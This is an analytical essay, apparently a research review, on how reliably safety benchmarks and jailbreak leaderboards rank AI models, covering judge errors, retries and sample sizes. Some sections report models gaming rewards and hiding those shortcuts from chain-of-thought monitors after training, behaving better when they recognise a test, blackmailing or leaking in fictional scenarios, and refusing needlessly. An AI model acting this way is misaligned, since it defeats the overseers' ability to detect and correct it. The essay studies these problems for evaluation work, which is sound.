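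Feng and colleagues compared two attack methods against GPT-4.1-mini and found that one had the lower success rate on single attempts but the higher rate when each had 15 attempts. They also used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000, with an average error of about 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a naive baseline. Testers could therefore estimate how systems would rank against persistent attackers without running every attempt.

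Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* states its rule clearly. It reports the "chance of a break within one attempt" for 54 models. On chemical weapons, this is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If each model's risk were the same for every request, 50 independent attempts at each request would raise these rates to about 51% and 95%. If a few requests always worked and the rest never did, the rates would stay at 1.4% and 5.7%. The single-attempt figures don't show which case is closer to the truth, so they can't settle which model would better resist repeated attempts.

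A model that refuses every request the first time can still answer some of them when asked again. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* describes a test in which Llama 2 gave no harmful answers when given each of 50 requests once. When the researchers made each request 100 times with the same wording, one judge found at least one harmful answer for 50% of the requests, a second for 80%, and a third for 100%.

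### How a judge can reverse the order

The effect of a judge's mistakes is easy to calculate. Let *p* be the true failure rate, *c* the share of real failures that the judge catches, and *f* the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. On average,

measured rate = *c* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

Suppose two systems have true failure rates of 10% and 15%, and the judge catches 90% of each system's failures. It wrongly flags 15% of the first system's safe answers but only 2% of the second's.

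| | True rate | Real failures caught | Safe answers flagged | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First system | 10% | 0.9 × 10% = 9% | 0.15 × 90% = 13.5% | 22.5% |
| Second system | 15% | 0.9 × 15% = 13.5% | 0.02 × 85% = 1.7% | 15.2% |

The safer system now looks worse. False alarms have a large effect here because most answers are safe, which gives the judge many chances to flag one wrongly. The order reverses when the judge flags more than about 7% of the first system's safe answers. If it flagged 15% of safe answers for both systems, the measured rates would be 22.5% and 26.3%, and the order would be correct.

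A tester who knows the error rates can correct for them by calculating (measured rate − *f*) / (*c* − *f*), which gives back 10% and 15%. Finding the error rates requires people to check a sample of answers from each system separately. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance for each system, which studies of jailbreaks rarely do. A single accuracy figure is not enough, as their example of two equally safe systems showed.

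There is evidence that the problem occurs in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier study in which two judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. In the same study, a rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while ChatGPT as the judge gave 64% and 36%. The two judges ranked the models in opposite orders, so at least one ranking is wrong, but the results don't show which.

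*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* reports an even larger gap for one family of attacks, whose success rate was 96.0% when judged by keywords and 2.7% when judged by a language model. The keyword judge counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. The researchers read 50 of the final responses and found that 31 only repeated the request.

In the same experiment, changing the judge reversed the order of some attacks but not the overall order of the models. Averaged over eight attacks, Llama 2 was the safest of the three models and Vicuna the least safe under all three judges, although Llama 2's average rate ranged from 10% to 45% depending on the judge. These models are small and older, with large differences between them, so the result may not hold for newer models with similar rates.

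Retries make a judge's false alarms matter more. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2% of safe answers, independently each time, and an attack counts as successful if any of 50 answers is flagged. A system that only gives safe answers would still have an attack success rate of 64%. A judge that is good enough for single attempts may therefore be useless for a test with many retries.

### What a test with no failures can prove

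As systems become safer, failures become too rare to compare with a small test. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates what a test that finds no failures can establish. If a system fails on a share *p* of prompts, the chance that *n* independent prompts reveal no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight test sets Kaur reviewed has 2,100.

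| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 520 prompts | Chance of no failures in 2,100 prompts | Prompts needed to cut that chance to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | about 0% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 29,956 |

A test with no failures still puts an upper limit on the failure rate. With no failures in 520 prompts, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate on prompts like these is below 0.57%. With 2,100 prompts, the limit is 0.14%. The test therefore can't distinguish between two systems that both had no failures, and one might still fail ten times as often as the other.

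Comparing two systems takes much more data than setting a limit on one system's failure rate. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,679 prompts per system to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 1% and 0.5%. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is 23%. If one system fails twice and the other never does, that is weak evidence that the second is safer, because when two equally safe systems fail twice in total, both failures come from the same system half the time.

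Kaur does not conclude that safety benchmarks are worthless, because the same benchmark can be informative about common failures and provide almost no evidence about rare catastrophic ones. A system that fails on 0.5% of prompts is about 14 times as likely to get through 520 prompts without a failure as one that fails on 1%, so a clean result helps distinguish the two rates. For failure rates of 0.05% and 0.1%, a clean result is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate, which is barely evidence.

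These calculations treat prompts as independent, but testers often write many prompts from one template. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 274 independent ones. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, adapting each to the last answer, has run one trial. That trial can still provide more evidence than a large benchmark. In a hypothetical example, a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptably safe ones. If it fails against a system, that is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 prompts with no unsafe answers, where an unsafe system would answer 0.1% of prompts unsafely and an acceptable one 0.05%. If the campaign also broke 85% of acceptable systems, its failure would be much weaker evidence. An attack success rate alone is not enough to tell how well an attack separates safe systems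 from unsafe ones.

Reports also need to state what they count. Kaur cites Anthropic's disclosure for Claude 2, which recorded harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts, or 1.2%. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, the rate per response could be from 0.2% to 1.2%. Only that rate shows how often a user would get a harmful response.

### Ranking by an attacker's cost

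In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI published a leaderboard that avoids several of these problems (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, *AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The team tested four leading models with 1,500 fixed attacks, 1,000 drawn at random from a large pool and 500 designed by an experienced red-teamer. The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. An attack counts as "universal" if it works on at least 75% of the 72 requests in at least one domain. To save money, the team ran all 72 only for attacks that had worked on at least half of the requests in two smaller tests.

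| | Universal attacks among 1,000 random ones | Universal attacks among 500 expert ones | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

All four models faced the same pool of attacks and requests, the same judge and the same definition of success. The cost measure also handles retries better than a plain success rate does, because the number of attempts is part of the result and testers don't have to choose it in advance. Timm and colleagues multiply the price of one attempt by the number of attacks someone would have to try and the number of attempts needed to check each one. They also adjust for working attacks that are nearly copies of each other.

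The broad order of the models looks solid. Grok's 63 universal attacks and Gemini's 18 differ by about five standard errors, and the order stayed the same under every setting of the cost formula that Timm and colleagues tried. Random and expert attacks also exposed the same weak points, with a correlation of 0.93 between their success rates across domains for Grok and Gemini.

The dollar figures are less reliable. They depend on what a developer charges, so doubling a model's price would double the cost of breaking it without improving its safeguards. The $14,000 is a lower limit based on finding no universal attack, much like Kaur's limits for clean results. If the team had tried ten times as many random attacks and still found no universal one, the limit would have risen about tenfold. It therefore cannot show which of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to break.

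FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says that $58 was enough for an attack on Grok that worked in every domain. But the technical report found no universal attack on Grok 4.5 in biology, where all four models tie. The statement also puts the cost for Grok in the cyber domain at $24, while a table in the report puts it at $206. These two figures may come from different formulas, since the report uses both a simple average of spending per universal attack and a fuller model of an attacker's costs.

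The judge could have contributed to the tie in biology. Compared with human labels, it wrongly flagged only 2.3% of failed attacks but missed 23.6% of successful ones, and 33% of those in biology. If it missed a third of every attack's successes, an attack that worked on all 72 biology requests would score 67% and fall short of the 75% threshold. The misses are probably not spread that evenly, because ten attacks passed the threshold in biology against the older Grok 4.3. Still, the judge's misses may have left some attacks that worked on most requests below the threshold.

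The team also did not check the judge on the two top models. It checked 100 responses from each of their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and human reviewers found no successful attacks. This is some evidence that the judge was not missing many successful attacks, but a sample with none cannot show how often the judge would miss one. The judge would have to be far worse on the top models to explain a gap of 63 to 0.

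The ranking also covers only fixed attacks, not those that adapt to a model's replies. Timm and colleagues describe adaptive attacks as more expensive but particularly effective against the best-defended models. They tested the models without a scaffold, and some settings, such as the reasoning level in the first round, differed between models.

A result of "none found" also depends on when the test was run. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*, the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 in June because of a cybersecurity jailbreak, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July after the problem was addressed. FAR.AI tested the model in the week of 13 July.

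## Do benchmarks that carry the same safety label agree on the order?

A leaderboard can rank models soundly on one test if it uses the same attacks, number of attempts and judge for every model. Readers usually want to know something broader, such as which model is less biased or better at refusing dangerous requests, and several benchmarks are meant to measure these qualities.

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed two checks on what a test measures, and recent works, including *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), apply them to AI. Convergent validity requires tests of the same property to produce similar rankings. Discriminant validity requires that tests of different properties not simply produce the same ranking. If an honesty test ranked people just as a vocabulary test does, it would probably be measuring vocabulary.

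Both checks usually use Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests give the same order, −1 when they give reverse orders, and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. For *n* models without ties, it is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (*n*(*n*² − 1)). If one test ranks five models A, B, C, D, E and another ranks them B, A, D, C, E, four models differ by one place each, and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8.

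### Fifty-six benchmarks and 53 models

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They sorted the benchmarks under 11 labels by what their designers said they measured. Four labels, including reasoning and knowledge, concern capability and cover 17 benchmarks. The other seven, including refusal and bias, concern safety and cover 39. They dropped four benchmarks on which the best model barely beat the median, and four on which scores depended mostly on whether a model used the expected answer format. They then compared the model rankings for every pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks.

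Correlations between benchmarks with the same capability label were on average 0.29 higher than correlations between benchmarks with the same safety label. Within the safety labels refusal, bias and safety detection (recognising unsafe text), correlations varied widely and were often close to zero or negative. The gap between capability and safety labels was 0.21 among models released before October 2024 and 0.38 among later ones, so older, weaker models do not explain it.

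Answers to individual questions also suggest that benchmarks with the same safety label differ more in what they measure than benchmarks with the same capability label. If two benchmarks measure one property, a single ability score for each model should predict its answers on both about as well as a separate score for each benchmark. On a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect prediction gets 1, using two scores improved the predictions by 0.012 for pairs with the same capability label and by 0.032 for pairs with the same safety label.

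The capability benchmarks have a different weakness, as they hardly distinguish one capability from another. With summarization left out, pairs of benchmarks with different capability labels agreed just as well as pairs with the same label, so a "reasoning" ranking of these models is nearly the same as a "knowledge" ranking.

A benchmark's design often mattered more than its label in determining which other benchmarks it agreed with. On average, the correlation between a benchmark's gender-bias and race-bias scores was 0.72 higher than the correlation between its gender-bias score and another benchmark's. Across reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests, how a test was scored (multiple-choice or open-ended, for example) also predicted agreement better than its label did.

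Desai and colleagues warn that low agreement does not prove the tests are bad, because a safety property may have many parts. They compare such a property to the Apgar score for newborns, which combines five signs that need not rise and fall together. Under the bias label, for example, one benchmark lowers a model's score if its income predictions differ between demographic groups, while another rewards a model for treating groups differently where the context calls for it. A model that always treats groups alike would do well on the first and badly on the second, and both tests could be sound.

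*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) tested 26 small models on five sets of safety tests. The rankings varied substantially across three of the sets, while the other two gave steadier results, partly because their prompts were shorter and simpler. The paper argues that when benchmarks for the same aspect of safety conflict, their results are useless for decisions. That is too strong if the aspect has several parts, since a buyer may care about only one of them. Whatever causes the disagreement, a score on one bias benchmark can't replace a score on another.

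### When the label is "agent safety"

The broader the label, the less reason there is to expect agreement. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared 18 models on three benchmarks that a developer might use to choose a safe agent. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task the agent completes. InjecAgent measures whether it obeys planted instructions, and R-Judge measures whether it can tell safe from unsafe behaviour in records of other agents. The model that came first on each did much worse on the other two:

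| Rank among 18 models | AgentHarm | InjecAgent | R-Judge (balanced accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 13 | 1 | 15 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8 | 12 | 1 |

As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, we shouldn't expect these three tests to agree, because they measure different behaviours. It would be a mistake to report the result of any one of them as an agent's overall safety.

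Tests of one narrow behaviour agreed more closely. AgentHarm's ranking correlated at 0.72 with the ranking from a separate jailbreak test, after adjusting for the models' general knowledge. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so their rankings should agree if the tests have convergent validity. The estimate is based on 19 models, and its 95% interval runs from 0.17 to 0.97.

Small samples of models can also show correlations that disappear in larger samples. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between AgentHarm and one of R-Judge's measures across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but the correlation was +0.02 across 18 models. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

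### The same answers under five scoring methods

Two benchmarks can disagree because they use different prompts or because they score the answers differently. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) separated these causes in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*. They took five benchmarks of harmful requests, all with categories drawn from AI companies' usage policies, and split each into its prompts and its scoring method, meaning the judge with its instructions, scale and threshold. They had thirteen open-weight models answer every prompt once and scored each answer with all five methods, which gave 25 combinations of prompt set and scoring method.

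The answers to one benchmark's prompts, ForbiddenQuestions, show how far a score can move when nothing about the models' behaviour changes:

| Scoring method | What it looks for | Answers scored as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Any level of answer to the question | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | A specific and convincing answer | about 45% |
| HarmEval | Ethical concern | about 35% |
| HEx-PHI | A high degree of compliance against policy | about 29% |
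| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | about 12% |

Across the experiment, changing the scoring method moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did, with a median standard deviation of 15.5 points against 9.9. The scoring method had the larger effect for only eight of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive. The design also can't separate the effects of the judge model, its instructions and the threshold.

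Khan and Hadfield-Menell also compared the models' ranks, which would stay the same if one method were uniformly stricter than another. They left out the ForbiddenQuestions method, which scored almost everything as unsafe. Google's Gemma 2 was always among the three safest models, and two models that developers had altered to stop them refusing were always among the four least safe. In the middle of the ranking, one model fine-tuned for finance ranged over nine places, and two other specialised models, one medical and one financial, ranged over six each. Any of these benchmarks would therefore be enough to spot a model with its refusals removed, but a buyer choosing between two ordinary models could get different answers from different benchmarks.

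Agreement also depended on the kind of harm. For each kind, Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared how well different benchmarks agreed with each other and how well results for that harm agreed with results for other harms in the same benchmark. Campbell and Fiske's approach requires the agreement between benchmarks to be higher.

| Average rank correlation | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
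|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Adult content | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Physical harm | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Economic harm | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Malware | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Illegal activity | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Financial advice | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Political campaigning | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Privacy | 0.29 | 0.69 |

The top four categories pass, three of them by less than 0.01. With 13 models, margins that small mean little, and so do the narrow failures for malware and illegal activity. The large differences between categories are more informative. Benchmarks mostly agree on which models help with fraud but barely agree on which handle privacy poorly.

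Even the categories that pass do not distinguish one harm from another well. A model's rank on fraud nearly predicts its rank on other harms in the same benchmark, so these scores may largely reflect a general readiness to comply. The sample included three models altered to stop refusing, which probably raised all the correlations, because such models rank near the bottom on almost any test.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell read the prompts on which the scoring methods disagreed most. One type asks how surveillance cameras can be used to obtain private information. Some methods count a substantive explanation as unsafe, while others count only step-by-step instructions. Fraud is less open to this kind of dispute, since a usable phishing email is harmful under most definitions.

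### One name, several tests

Even benchmarks with the same name can be different tests. HarmBench is a set of requests for help with things such as cybercrime, misinformation and chemical weapons. AIMS's *HarmBench*, a page from a Stanford research lab, describes two versions in use. Stanford's HELM Safety leaderboard sends each request to the model directly and grades the reply with its own judge. The original HarmBench wraps the requests in attack methods designed to overcome refusals and uses a different judge, built on Llama 2. A high HELM score is evidence that a model refuses direct requests, but much weaker evidence that it would resist a determined attacker. In HELM's own experiment, GPT-4 Turbo lost its lead under attack.

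The same has happened to XSTest, the test for needless refusals. According to AIMS's *XSTest*, the original study used two human annotators and GPT-4 to grade answers on a four-level scale, and HELM's version differs from it. Desai and colleagues graded answers a third way, with an open-weight Qwen model as the judge.

Small changes in a test's instructions can change its scores. When Desai and colleagues reran a reasoning test called bAbI, they told the models to reply with a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 questions asked for a two-step route, such as "west north". Of the 53 models, 47 scored zero on all 52 of those questions.

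Scores, like tests, can't be compared by their names alone. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 safety benchmarks released between 2018 and 2026, along with the definitions of their measures. Three of them report a "safety score". In one, it means that the model leaked no forbidden information. In another, it is an equally weighted measure of safety for a particular user, and in the third, it is a weighted measure of medical safety. Some attack success rates count every success, while others count only distinct strategies or grade the severity. Solanke did not count how often such conflicts occur, so the catalogue doesn't show how common they are.

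### When capability passes for safety

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) give the best-known explanation for misleading safety labels in *Safetywashing*, a term for presenting general progress in AI as progress in safety. They took models' results on standard capability tests and extracted the first principal component, the weighted combination of tests that explains the most variation between the models. It captured about 71% of the variation among chat models. They then checked how closely scores on each safety benchmark followed it.

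| Safety benchmark (chat models) | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.83 |
| ETHICS (moral judgements) | 0.80 |
| BBQ, unanswerable questions (bias) | 0.29 |
| HarmBench, six categories of direct request | −0.37 to 0.24 |
| Sycophancy | −0.73 |
| WMDP (dangerous knowledge) | −0.86 to −0.87 |

A positive correlation with capability means that more capable models score as safer. A ranking on TruthfulQA or ETHICS therefore added little to a capability ranking. WMDP has the opposite problem. It counts knowledge of biological, chemical and cyber threats as unsafe, so capable models rank low almost by definition. Ren and colleagues objected that a benchmark highly correlated with capability can't show whether safety work made a difference. They did not consider a high correlation bad in itself, since it may mean that a problem will shrink as models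 improve.

These figures describe the models of 2024, and later work has partly supported them. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks labelled ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with benchmarks that had other safety labels, though only by 0.04 on average. The case against BBQ's accuracy score is stronger, because the score correlated 0.15 more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. One BBQ question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't say. A biased model might answer "John", but so might an unbiased model that reasons badly. This matters because, of the bias benchmarks in the study, BBQ accuracy was the only one OpenAI reported for GPT-5 and the only one Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

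Wang and colleagues found no single relationship between capability and safety. Among 21 models, those with more general knowledge were more likely to blackmail or leak information in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and safe behaviour. With 19 more models included, the correlation weakened to −0.16, though the estimates are uncertain enough that the difference may be due to chance. Knowledge was almost unrelated to resisting jailbreaks in the original group (0.08) and moderately related in the larger one (0.34). A correlation measured on older models is therefore a poor basis for correcting a ranking of newer ones.

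As in *HarnessRisk*, a model can also appear safe because it is incompetent. AgentHarm gives a low harm score to an agent that tries to carry out a harmful task and fails, which may have helped Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, rank first. That can't be the only reason, because Mistral Nemo, which has similarly weak scores on hard science questions, ranked 15th.

### When refusal passes for safety

A system that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a benchmark that contains only harmful requests. Researchers built over-refusal tests such as XSTest to catch this. Desai and colleagues found an average correlation of −0.42 between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, so systems that do better on one kind of test tend to do worse on the other. The correlation was −0.51 among older models and −0.30 among newer ones, so developers may be getting better at achieving both.

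Refusals can distort other tests as well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 WMDP questions, and Desai and colleagues scored each refusal as a wrong answer. Under this scoring, a model that can explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous but refuses to do so gets the same mark as one that can't explain it. That may be fair for a chat service with its safeguards in place, but the difference is important for an open-weight model because users can remove its refusals.

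R-Judge rewards a similar kind of blanket caution. Its main score, F1, combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that answers "unsafe" every time has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.69. Wang and colleagues point out that this beats five of the 21 models they tested, all of which could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. The program's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on safe and unsafe records, is only 0.5, the same as random guessing.

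Another remedy is to score both sides of the task together. NESSiE, a benchmark in Solanke's catalogue, pairs a case where the model must withhold information with one where it must provide it, and the model passes only if it gets both right. In an invented example, system A refuses 99% of harmful requests and 40% of harmless ones, while system B refuses 95% and 5%. A ranks first on harmful requests alone. If results on the two halves of a pair are independent, B ranks first on pairs, because it passes 90% of them (0.95 × 0.95) and A passes 59% (0.99 × 0.60).

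The joint score is a better guide for someone choosing an office assistant. But B answers five times as many harmful requests as A, so A is still the safer system for someone worried about help with biological weapons.

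## Were the systems tested under equal conditions and examined equally hard?

Two systems can get the same questions and scoring and still not be tested equally. One model may recognise more often that it is being tested, reveal less in its written reasoning, or run behind a filter that the other lacks. People may also have spent much longer looking for faults in one system than in the other.

### Models that recognise the test

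Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. It can distort a ranking if models behave differently when they recognise a test. In an invented example, models A and B both misbehave in 20% of the cases they take for real use and in 2% of the cases they recognise as tests. Model A recognises 80% of a benchmark's cases as tests, so its measured rate of misbehaviour is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 20%, or 5.6%. Model B recognises 20% of them, so its measured rate is 16.4%. A leads by almost 11 percentage points, even though both models would misbehave equally often in real use, as long as neither mistakes real use for a test. If A misbehaved in 70% of the cases it took for real use, its measured rate would be 15.6%, still lower than B's.

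*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. It used 746 records of chats and agent work, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about a record, such as whether the output would probably go to a user or to an evaluator. The record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The final measure is the chance that a randomly chosen test record scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

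The models scored from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each got their best score from the newest of their models tested. This makes comparisons between generations suspect, because if a new model misbehaves less in tests than its predecessor, part of the improvement may be that it recognizes tests better.

Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit, because a model that can spot a test when asked may not consider the question otherwise. Counting the models' own remarks about being tested gives a lower limit. In work they cite by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) adds that this model often understood the precise purpose of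 the test. Anthropic reported that remarks about being tested rose from 20% to 80% during Claude Sonnet 4.5's training. Models that don't write out their reasoning make such remarks less than 1% of the time, which is weak evidence that they are unaware of being tested.

Rankings by evaluation awareness can also mislead, because the scores depend on who produced the conversations and how the questions are worded. Li and colleagues found that every judge model rated conversations produced by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. If testers fill the "real" half of the data with one company's conversations, they change the scores and can change the order of the models. A fixed set of questions that worked well for one model understated another's ability by up to 0.08, more than half the gap between the best and worst of the 12 models. The team therefore picked the best questions for each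 model separately. They also developed an adjustment for who produced the conversations, but the scores above do not include it.

Evaluators can reduce the problem, but none of their methods eliminates it. They can make tests more realistic, for instance by taking a real conversation, deleting the last reply and having the tested model write a new one. They can also alter the internal activity associated with recognising a test and check whether the model behaves worse. Several groups, including Anthropic, have shown that this changes safety-relevant behaviour. But it requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers rarely have for closed models, and it may affect more than the model's awareness of being tested.

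An easier option is to discard every run in which the model mentions a test. But this keeps runs in which the model recognized the test without saying so, and it leaves the models with different mixes of cases.

Recognising a test doesn't always make a model look safer. PulseAugur's *Google DeepMind*, a summary of research by that company, reports that Gemini's rate of unethical actions sometimes rose when it treated a scenario as a game or a simulation without consequences. A fixed penalty for awareness would push such a model's score in the wrong direction. Li and colleagues recommend reporting awareness scores next to safety results, which lets readers see where a lead is doubtful. Readers still can't tell how large the lead would be in real use, because the scores measure whether a model can recognise a test, not what it does as a result.

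### When shortcuts disappear from the written reasoning

Testers often use a second model to read the first one's written reasoning and look for signs of cheating. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines monitorability as the extent to which monitors can catch a particular system. It reports that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. A ranking based on what monitors find requires them to catch the same share of bad behaviour in every system.

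A Google training run shows how training can break that condition. The run involved reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task. Google had accidentally applied its penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well as its work. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

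Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, in line with the 26% increase, and that a monitor catches exactly the shortcuts the model mentions.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Share unmentioned | 11.2% | 36.4% |
| Shortcuts the monitor catches | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts it misses | 11 | 46 |

The monitor would record a 10% improvement in a model that had become 26% worse. A cruder monitor that counted suspicious words would record a 61% improvement.

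The same arithmetic applies to two different models. If a monitor flags 8% of each model's tasks, but one model leaves 11.2% of its shortcuts unmentioned and the other 36.4%, they actually take shortcuts on 9.0% and 12.6% of tasks. To correct for this, a tester would need to know what share of its shortcuts each model leaves unmentioned. That requires identifying shortcuts from the models' actions, and a tester who can do that doesn't need to rank the models by their reasoning.

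The run was small and did not contribute to any production model, so it is not evidence that Gemini 4 hides its shortcuts. In a comparable Google run where the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks at a roughly constant rate, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence. Dragan and Popa (2026) use the case in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* to explain why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

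Developers seldom publish enough about training for outsiders to know which models had such a penalty, whether deliberately or by accident. Models also differ in how well they can control their written reasoning on request. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on this than all current models, and that nobody knew this when the model was released because the benchmark did not yet exist. OpenAI found that its models reasoned more about oversight and feedback as training went on, and cautions that such reasoning may not stay readable in the text.

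Monitors that read a model's internal activity could avoid part of the problem. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes detectors built on an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking. To use them for a ranking, testers would still have to measure misses and false alarms separately for each model, as with any other judge.

### Two companies test each other's models

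Testers also need equal access, which is hard to arrange between competing companies. In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of testing each other's public models. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported that the simulated scenarios covered abuse, sycophancy, sabotage and self-preservation, and that no model appeared seriously misaligned. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved most robustly. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated more often with abuse and sometimes gave detailed instructions for making drugs.

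The companies had relaxed some external safeguards for these tests, so the results describe the models more than the products. They also warned against treating the exercise as an exact comparison, because each had different access to the other's models and knew its own much better. That familiarity could bias the results in either direction. A company may already have trained its models to pass the tests it brings, which would raise their scores, but it also knows which weaknesses to test for.

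The exercise is better evidence about differences among one company's models than about differences between companies. Anthropic gave OpenAI's models the same kind of outside examination, yet they ranged from the most robust of all to some of the most compliant with abuse. Ranking the two companies from these results would require choosing which OpenAI model should represent the company.

### Open weights and hosted services

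Conditions differed more in the US government's tests of Chinese models. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reported in September 2025 that, in tests by its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than leading US models to follow malicious instructions meant to derail them. CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* reports that in the jailbreak tests, DeepSeek's models responded to 94% of malicious prompts and US models to 8%.

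The main objection to comparisons of this kind is that a hosted service may have filters that a downloaded open-weight model lacks. If two identical models each comply with 20% of harmful requests, and one runs behind a filter that stops nine in ten of those answers, the measured rates are 20% and 2%. A filter would have to stop about 91% of the harmful answers to produce the whole gap between 94% and 8%. We therefore can't tell from those two rates alone how much of the gap comes from training.

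CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) documents such a difference. CAISI reached OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services and, for its security and safeguard tests, left on the filters that public users get. It downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers without adding filters, to match the setup of a user who hosts the model. CAISI warns that tests of the Chinese developers' own services might give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

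The reply to the objection is that many people run open-weight models themselves, but the usage figures only partly support this. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by more than 1,000% between January 2025 and CAISI's evaluation, and that DeepSeek V3.1 received 97.5 million queries in four weeks through OpenRouter, which gives users access to models that others host. Download counts don't measure how many copies people use, and the OpenRouter queries went to hosted models, whose safeguards may differ from those of a downloaded copy.

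CAISI's comparison is the right one for a company choosing between an American cloud service and running its own copy of GLM-5.2. It is a poor guide for someone who uses Z.ai's chat service, and it can't show which developer trained its model more carefully. It also understates the risk of deliberate misuse of GLM-5.2, because CAISI left the model's learned refusals intact and a determined user can remove them. CAISI therefore calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse such models.

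The same assessment also used different conditions for different questions. To measure the models' maximum capability, CAISI tested the US models with their filters off. GPT-5.5 then earned 40.7% of the available points on ExploitBench, a test of building software attacks, and GLM-5.2 earned 21.4%. When CAISI tested safeguards on ten of these tasks, GLM-5.2 never refused. A model can therefore rank last for refusals and still be less useful to an attacker than a stronger model whose safeguards have failed.

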